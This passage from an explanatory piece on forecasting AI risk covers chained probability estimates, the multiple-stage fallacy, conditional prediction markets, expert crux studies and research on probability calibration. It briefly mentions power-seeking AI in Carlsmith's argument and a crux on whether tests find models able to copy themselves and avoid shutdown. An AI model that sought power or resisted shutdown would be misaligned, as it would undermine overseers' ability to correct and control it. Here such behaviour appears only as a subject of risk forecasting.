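The fourth step, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking software, shows why the condition matters. At that point in the argument, people have strong reasons to build such systems, and safe ones are much harder to make. Carlsmith says that the chance of serious failures goes up a lot under these assumptions, though such damage may sound far-fetched today.

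He calls his result unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small increases in the steps can double the product. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain to forecast a different event. They call AGI "transformative" if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use at scale by 2043. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

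| Step by 2043, given the earlier ones | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
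| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Without the five possible derailments, the product would still be only 1.1%, so the conclusion depends mainly on the technical steps, especially the 16% for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got that figure by estimating how much computing AGI might need, using the human brain as a guide, and how much cheaper chips might become. Changing the 16% to 50%, with everything else the same, raises the final answer to about 1.2%.

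### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this method altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes a forecast by the polling analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each one a 50% chance, which makes about 1.6% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had him at 74%.

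*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main explanation, which is that Silver failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Silver probably estimated the late stages using the Trump he knew at the start instead of picturing a candidate who had already won the early ones, which is the same mistake as in the example of the ten 70% estimates.

People also make errors because they don't like to give high probabilities. Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that a market price of 75% must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that. Without a market to point to, a forecaster who said 90% would have sounded overconfident. The entry warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of this error. For example, someone who believes that each of ten steps has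 a 95% chance should conclude 60%. If she cautiously lowers each step to 85%, she gets 20%, which makes her far too confident that the whole thing won't happen.

A chain can also leave out alternative routes. If the event can happen without one of the listed steps, the product is too low even if every number in it is correct. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to Carlsmith's report, along with the objection that it judged the steps as if they were independent.

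Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He agrees that people may estimate conditional probabilities badly, that adding premises tends to lower the answer, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But he notes that some events really do require many things to happen, and that using only one or two premises can hide this. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he was trying to make his numbers consistent and, as he says, was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

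Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds" but deny making either error. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI and conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and some of their numbers reflect this conditioning. They expect chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than they would otherwise predict, because they assume AGI already exists. The same assumption makes them more worried about war and regulation, since a country may attack if a rival invents AGI, and frightened voters may demand limits. Conditioning can therefore lower the probability of a later step as well as raise it, which critics of these chains tend to overlook.

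It is harder to tell from the 16% whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conditioned the cost step enough on the earlier steps. By that point, researchers have already invented AGI and taught it to learn quickly, presumably on hardware they could afford. That is evidence against the most extreme guesses about how much computing AGI needs, so it ought to raise the chance of low running costs and, in turn, the chance of making enough chips.

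Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method goes too far. The multiplication rule is true, and a forecaster who states only a final number may have made the same mistakes unseen. A chain at least lets a critic name the step he disputes. Other methods can have a built-in bias too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten routes at 10% each give the event a 65% chance if they are independent, but if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the true figure could be close to 10%.

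### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

A chain of conditional probabilities can be correct even if no step causes the next. Each probability only has to match how often a step happens among the futures where the earlier steps have happened. But policymakers usually want to know how the risk would change if they acted, and a conditional forecast can mislead them about that.

Suppose governments are considering a treaty to limit a dangerous technology. There is a 30% chance that the world turns out to be alarming, with frequent accidents and near misses, and a 70% chance that it stays calm. Alarmed governments sign the treaty with 80% probability, calm ones with 10%. The treaty works. It halves the risk of catastrophe in both worlds, from 20% to 10% in the alarming one and from 2% to 1% in the calm one. (All these numbers are invented.)

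In a hundred futures, governments sign the treaty in 24 alarming ones and 7 calm ones. They don't sign it in 6 alarming and 63 calm ones. The risk of catastrophe in each group is

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{treaty}) = \frac{24 \times 0.10 + 7 \times 0.01}{31} \approx 8\%,$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no treaty}) = \frac{6 \times 0.20 + 63 \times 0.02}{69} \approx 3.6\%.$$

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report these two figures, and a minister who read them as effects would conclude that the treaty more than doubles the risk. The risk is higher with a treaty because most of the futures with treaties are alarming ones. To find the effect, imagine that every future gets the treaty, and then that none does:

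| | With the treaty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the futures where governments choose this | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Risk if all futures had this | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Statisticians write the quantity in the bottom row as $P(A \mid \text{do}(B))$, the chance of A if someone brings B about, whatever the circumstances. It equals $P(A \mid B)$ only when A does not influence B and nothing that influences B also influences A by a path that bypasses B.

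### The dispute over conditional markets

This problem has caused a long argument about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition fails. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed since 1999 that organizations use these markets to make decisions, an idea he later called futarchy. *Conditional Markets*, a set of his slides, gives the example of a troop deployment, comparing the price in a market on war if the US moves its troops with the price in a market on war if it doesn't.

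The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that comparing conditional probabilities gives correlations, not necessarily causal effects. One example was a real market, traded in points instead of money, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon that year. The implied chance was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation, but the same prices could arise if they saw a declaration as a sign that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realized, and so more likely to take other risks.

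Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if everyone agrees in advance to do whatever the prices favor. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, so the overall chance is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the seller will first measure the coin and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails. The contract is then worth 60 cents, because the bet only goes ahead if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A well-informed market acts like a less precise version of that measurement. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe as long as low prices cancel the bets. No trader's profit depends on what would have happened in the canceled cases, so the prices carry no information about it.

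In another of Dynomight's examples, traders choose between coin A, which lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B, which has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market. He arranged to reveal whether B was the heads coin or the tails coin a day before trading closed. Until then, traders priced B far above A. They had little to lose, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

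In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He says he has discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision just before making it so that nothing can come out in between. The final prices in Bailey's market were sound because the reveal came before the market closed.

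Dynomight's answer was a version with no fixed closing date. Each day there is an equal small chance that the market closes or that the organizer reveals coin B. If traders reason correctly, the price $u$ of a B contract satisfies

$$u = 0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times (0.59 + 0.41u),$$

where the first term covers an early close and the second an early reveal, with a refund if the coin is tails. This gives 74 cents for a coin with a 59% chance of heads. The same equation prices a coin with only a 45% chance at 62 cents, which is more than coin A, so whenever the market closed before the reveal it would pick a clearly worse coin. Hanson's solution is to run a new market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option.

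Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, provided that people read them like observational statistics, and Hanson agrees that a naive reading can mislead. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson states that causal and conditional estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. A company board that decides an hour after trading ends may be able to rule this out. A panel that forecasts risk with and without a treaty in the 2030s can't, because governments will learn a great deal before they decide, and what they learn will affect whether they sign.

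Both agree that randomizing the decision would solve the problem. If a coin flip settled the treaty, 30% of futures would be alarming whether or not there was a treaty. The conditional risks would then equal the causal ones, 3.7% and 7.4%. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, and may use the prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Hanson, in a passage quoted by the forum commenter vin, thinks it would be less burdensome to reject at random about 5% of the changes that a system would otherwise adopt. But this corrects only the estimates for not adopting a change.

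The die has to be real, though, and traders won't bother to bet if it never comes up 20. This may be acceptable for research grants or website rules, but governments probably wouldn't accept a one-in-twenty chance of a coin flip deciding an arms treaty. For decisions like that, the practical option is to ask about the alarming and calm worlds separately. This works perfectly in the treaty example, where the forecasts would be 10% against 20% in the alarming world and 1% against 2% in the calm one. In reality, nobody can list everything that affects both the treaty and the risk, as Dynomight warns about a similar proposal.

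### Cruxes as conditional questions

Conditional probabilities are the right tool for finding out what people disagree about. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposed views on AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. The results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study.

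For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read, argued online and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the discussions weren't the reason their estimates had changed. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

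The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A crux takes three forecasts: how likely the event is, how likely catastrophe is if it happens, and how likely catastrophe is if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the better cruxes with these figures:

| | Catastrophe, today's view | Chance of the crux event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
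|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the law of total probability makes the unconditional forecast an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The concerned participant would be much less worried if the event happened, but she doesn't expect it to, and the more likely outcome would change her forecast by less than five percentage points. At least half of each group had a crux whose answer would be at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

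These questions explained only a small part of the disagreement. The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. The effect is small partly because each side's possible updates must average out to its present view. If both sides think a crux event equally likely, the average gap after it resolves is therefore the same as today's.

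Treating the dispute as a chain makes it easier to see where the two groups disagree. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of catastrophe given that it arrives is roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. (Dividing medians, like multiplying them, is only approximate.) So nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Much of it is also about timing, since the groups' medians for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% and 30%. The skeptics were also warier of theoretical arguments with many steps, such as Carlsmith's.

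In a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to produce better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which plausible events would greatly change that estimate. They used the answers to write 75 questions with strict resolution rules. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do serious administrative harm, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then forecast the events and said how each result would change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

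Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to these superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but that gain is from a very low base. The best new question, about large numbers of deaths caused by AI and a weak response to them, gave the superforecasters about 6% of the information an oracle could, and the best platform question gave 0.28%. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because it comes from eight forecasters answering quickly about tiny probabilities. Most of the interviewed experts were worried about AI and most of the superforecasters weren't, so differences in which questions the two groups valued might come from their opinions or from their forecasting skill.

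A platform question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%, though that was the fifth-highest score among the ten platform questions. The score could be low because the superforecasters thought restrictions were unlikely, or because they expected them mainly in alarming worlds, as with the treaty, so that the bad news restrictions would signal nearly cancels out their benefit. The low score therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters thought restrictions would do nothing.

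## How people answer probability questions in controlled experiments

Multiplying and averaging forecasts only helps if the numbers people state match what they believe. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. They can score responses immediately, and also change a few words of a question to see how responses change. But few of the questions are about technology, or even about the future.

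### Confidence in general knowledge

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on an experiment with 71 people, gives a typical question: "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" The participant picks an answer and states the probability that it is correct, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. After many such questions, the experimenter groups the answers by stated probability and counts how many in each group are correct, much as Brier did with rain forecasts.

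*Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviews the early experiments. Weather forecasters, who had years of practice at stating probabilities, were well calibrated. Most other people were overconfident, especially on hard questions. In a 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants got 53% right, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. On easy sets of questions, where people get more than about 80% right, they tend to be underconfident. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard–easy effect.

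If the effect is real, people are probably overconfident in technology forecasts, which are very hard questions. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that much of it is a statistical artifact. Researchers measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, and they use that same share to measure difficulty, so luck affects both. Suppose everyone answers 20 questions with 70% confidence and is perfectly calibrated. By chance, some people will get 12 right (60%) and others 16 (80%). The first group will appear to have been 10 points overconfident on a hard set, and the second 10 points underconfident on an easy set.

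The answer scale can also make people look overconfident. On a question with two options, nobody can state less than 50% confidence in their chosen answer. If people get only 45% of a set of trick questions right, they will look overconfident even if they always state 50%.

The choice of questions may matter most. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked people which of two German cities had more inhabitants, drawing the cities at random from a list. Average confidence was 71% and accuracy was 72%. On a conventional set of general-knowledge questions, confidence was 67% and accuracy was 53%. One explanation is that people rely on clues that usually work, such as whether a city has a famous football team, and quiz writers favor questions on which those clues fail. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the published experiments, controlling for the scale and the built-in dependence on luck,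 and found that the hard–easy effect nearly disappeared.

This matters for technology forecasts because question writers pick developments that seem open and interesting rather than drawing them at random, so a poor score can partly reflect their choices. The direction of the error also varies. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) notes that Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making them more extreme removed much of the bias.

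*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a person whose probabilities are logically consistent should always expect to be well calibrated if she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, she should expect it only if she considers the events independent. Long-range AI forecasts usually meet neither condition, so a reasonable person could give 80% to each of thirty AI developments while thinking it quite possible that nearly all of them will fail together.

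Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced effort. Experiments on training have had mixed results. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved calibration on the task people practiced and helped modestly on several related tasks, but didn't help on two others. About a third of the participants had done well on some tasks before training. An easier method is to make people think of objections. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants choose an answer and then write down a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Only writing a reason against it made their confidence more appropriate.

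### How often stated ranges contain the answer

Overconfidence is much harder to explain away when people state ranges. In these experiments, a participant gives a low and a high value for some quantity, such as the length of a river, so that she is 90% sure the truth lies between them. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) asked both two-option and range questions, and designed their analysis to avoid the artifacts. They found little overconfidence on the two-option questions but a lot on the range questions. Fewer than half of the 90% ranges contained the truth, as in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed.

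People do no better when asked for ranges that they are 98% sure contain the truth. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that the truth falls outside such ranges between 20% and 50% of the time, instead of 2%. It also describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all wrong.

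Financial forecasts show a similar gap outside the laboratory. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected thousands of stock-market forecasts from chief financial officers of US companies. Market returns fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Juslin and his colleagues found that people are much less overconfident when the experimenter supplies a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer than when they state a range themselves. This suggests that people know more about their own ignorance than one would infer from their stated ranges. For long-range forecasts, it's a reason to prefer "How likely is AGI by 2050?" to "Give your 80% range."

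Even moderate overprecision has large consequences for a range of dates. Suppose that in 2026 an expert gives 2035 to 2065 as her 80% range for some technology, but ranges like hers contain the true date only half the time. The following illustration, which is not an estimate for any real forecast, shows how wide her range should be.

We assume the waiting time is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This rules out arrival before 2026 and allows for very long delays. The expert's range of 9 to 39 years from now is 2.20 to 3.66 in natural logarithms. The midpoint of the logarithms is 2.93, which is 0.73 from each end and corresponds to about 19 years, or 2045.

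On a bell curve, the central 80% extends 1.9 times as far from the middle as the central 50% does. If the stated range is really a 50% range, the distance of 0.73 has to grow to about 1.39:

$$e^{2.93 - 1.39} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}, \qquad e^{2.93 + 1.39} \approx 75 \text{ years}.$$

The corrected 80% range is roughly 2031 to 2101.

| | As stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 2035–2065 | 2031–2101 |
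| Median | 2045 | 2045 |
| Chance of arrival before 2035 | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival after 2065 | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival after 2100 | under 1% | 10% |

The upper end moves by 36 years and the lower end by 4, but the change at the lower end may matter more to anyone who has to prepare. Widening the range by the same number of years on each side would give about 2021 to 2079, which starts before the forecast was made.

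The correction assumes that the expert's median is right and that the true value falls above her range as often as below it. It roughly doubles the width of her range on the logarithmic scale. That isn't extreme by laboratory standards, since Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

### Percentages against "1 in X"

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of global disasters. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for human extinction by 2100 as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The Institute's report on the tournament also describes a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human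 extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which put them between the two groups of forecasters.

The researchers then asked the same sample a different question. They listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). For each risk, participants chose a number for X in the phrase "1 in X".

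| Median answer | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| As "1 in X", after the list of events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| First answer divided by second | 750,000 | 600,000 |

A change this large is hard to call a refinement of the same opinion. But the test changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner design would give some people the list with percentages (lightning at about 0.0003%) and others a "1 in X" question with only common events as examples.

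Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes a follow-up in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the rarest events from the list, they found that several people had been choosing the lowest number they saw. Karger says these people may have been badly miscalibrated, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low.

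Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can only express "almost certainly not" as 0% or 1%. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether she put the chance at zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She seems to have used 15% to mean "not very worried".

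Probably neither format shows what people believe, if "belief" means a number that someone could use to compare costs and benefits. A simple check shows that the 1-in-15-million figure is too low. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which gives a crude estimate of about 1 in 13,000 for the chance of extinction by 2100, even with no new technology. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but few of the survey's participants can have had a reason to make their estimate a thousand times lower.

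Extreme odds are also generally a sign of overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and then gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, so odds of 9 to 1 would have been appropriate. People were judging their own knowledge rather than forecasting rare events, but the results show that much higher odds can come with only somewhat greater accuracy.

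Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make a related point about scientists' calculations in *Probing the Improbable*. If scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure is the probability *if their argument is sound*. By the law of total probability, the overall risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk in that case.

Suppose a person's reasoning gives a risk of 1 in 15 million, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 150 times her original figure. To defend a tiny probability, a person therefore needs both a good argument and extreme confidence in that argument.

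The 5% is not necessarily right, because the percentage scale may have influenced it as much as the list influenced the other figure. But AI's share of the total extinction risk was similar in both formats, at roughly 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second (these are ratios of medians, so they are approximate). People seem to have had a rough sense of how AI compares with other threats, but hardly any sense of how large the threats are in absolute terms. Surveys of the public may therefore be more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them.

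When Karger gave his interview, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tested whether experts would change their answers as much. One of its employees, commenting on the Institute's announcement in a personal capacity, guessed that experts and superforecasters would change less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even if the effect on superforecasters were a factor of a thousand instead of a million, it would matter enormously. There is slight evidence that a whole-number scale doesn't restrict experts to whole numbers. The Institute reports that in the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that, if progress is slow, an AI-related catastrophe would kill over 10% of humanity by 2030. But people who are willing to type decimals could still be influenced by a list of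 examples.

Research on risk communication hasn't shown that either percentages or frequencies are clearly better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests frequencies, such as 5 in 10,000, for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. For weather, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a probability better than a frequency. These studies mostly test whether people understand a number they are given, which is a different task from estimating the probability of an unprecedented event.

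Researchers can study that task by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. So examples don't always push people towards tiny numbers. But lightning deaths are closely comparable to sting deaths, and there is no similarly close comparison for human extinction.

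Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind. In forecasts from a few hundred people, some ways of asking had produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but Karger didn't know whether the difference would hold up. A reader commenting on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, the Institute's outline of this work, suggests measuring how well each XPT forecaster estimates small probabilities and giving less weight to the weaker ones. That could show, without waiting until 2100, whether the high estimates of extinction risk come mainly from people who are bad at estimating small probabilities.

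### Splitting an event changes its probability

Listing what an event includes can also change the probability people give it. In a study by Tversky and Koehler (1994), Stanford students estimated that 58% of deaths come from natural causes. Other students estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, though they cover the same deaths.

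Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description calls to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence, $s$, and the judged probability of A as against B is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Naming the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid, so the parts have more support in total than the general description. For example, suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't" has 98, which gives a judged probability of 2%. If someone asks instead about catastrophes from AI weapons, AI accidents and AI-assisted terrorism, and each has a support of 1.2, their total is 3.6 out of 101.6. The judged probability rises to about 3.5%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

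Professional knowledge doesn't prevent this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave physicians a description of a patient and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added to 164%. The intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, including those who had just trained in a structured method for comparing hypotheses, made the same kind of error. Rescaling each analyst's answers to obey the rules of probability and then averaging the results across analysts cut the error in their judgments by 61%.

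In later experiments, Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual examples of an event can instead lower the probability people give it, because they concentrate on those examples and neglect the likelier ones. So a survey that describes AI catastrophe through one far-fetched story may get lower answers than a survey that doesn't specify how it happens.

People also overlook what a list leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have raised their probability for "all other problems" about sixfold, but they only roughly doubled it. When people use chains or lists to estimate AI risk, a long list of routes to disaster can raise the estimate by making each route vivid, and a short list can lower it because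 readers forget the routes it omits.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) identified a different influence, now called partition dependence. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but answers to the first were higher, drawn towards one half instead of one seventh. People apparently start by giving each possibility an equal probability and then don't adjust enough. Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the bias gets smaller as people know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis have it.

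This pull toward equal shares could affect answers to a question about dates. Suppose someone believes AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, but her answers are a weighted average of her beliefs (70%) and an equal split among the options (30%, a weight invented for this example). If a survey offers five periods, three of which end by 2050, she will give those three a total of $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 60 = 46\%$. If it offers four periods, only one of which ends by 2050, she will give that one $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 25 = 35.5\%$. The same pull may have raised LEAP's 23% for rapid progress, since an equal split among three scenarios gives each 33%. Surveys of AI researchers have used several formats, and the researchers' answers also vary with the wording.

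Asking for percentiles avoids the problem, because people don't have to divide probability among periods, but it brings back the narrow ranges. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) instead asked people to spread their probability over intervals covering every possible value, then computed ranges from the answers. These ranges contained the truth more often than ranges people stated directly. The pull towards equal shares probably helped, since it leads people to give unlikely values more weight. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares percentile questions with interval questions in simulations and in data from 1,147 people who completed five surveys. In the simulations, the percentile format recovered differences in forecasters' skill, but it can do this even if all the forecasters give ranges that are too narrow.

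Researchers can detect inconsistent answers before the outcome is known. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues discuss evidence that groups can become more accurate if they give more weight to members whose answers obey the rules of probability. However, a person's answers can obey those rules and still be wrong.

### What people understand by "if"

Conditional questions assume that people will set aside the futures in which the condition fails. Evans, Handley and Over tested something close to this in 2003. They described a pack of cards and asked how likely a statement such as "If the card is yellow, then it has a circle on it" was to be true of a card drawn at random. Take a pack with 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. There are three ways to read the statement:

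| Reading of "if yellow, then circle" | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Among the yellow cards, the share with circles | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| The share of all cards that are yellow *and* have circles | 1 of 37 | 3% |
| The share of all cards that don't break the rule | 33 of 37 | 89% |

About half of the participants gave the conditional probability (first row), and a large minority gave the probability that both things are true (second row). Hardly anyone used the last reading, which comes from elementary logic textbooks.

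Some of those people seem to have taken a shortcut. Fugard, Pfeifer and colleagues (2011) gave participants 71 problems of this type, using dice with colored shapes on their sides. The share who gave the conditional probability rose from about 40% at the start to nearly 80% by the end, mostly because people stopped answering with the joint probability. They did this without being taught the right reading. The conditional answers also took about half a second longer, which fits the idea that leaving out the cases where the condition fails takes extra effort.

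People do better with more realistic sentences. Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007) used claims about cause and effect, such as what would happen if nurses' pay rose. How likely people found these claims depended far more on the conditional probability than on how likely the condition was. Survey questions also usually state the condition and then ask for a probability ("If AI progress is rapid, how likely is a catastrophe?"), instead of asking whether a whole if-sentence is true. So a smaller share of people probably misread forecasting questions than misread the cards, but these experiments don't show how much smaller.

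Even a modest share could matter when researchers put conditional questions to the public. In the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Imagine a member of the public who holds exactly these views. She gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%, and thinks that moderate progress would make the chance of catastrophe 5%. If she reads "if" as "and", her answers change:

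| Scenario | Catastrophe, given the scenario | Catastrophe and the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Rapid | 10% | 2.0% |

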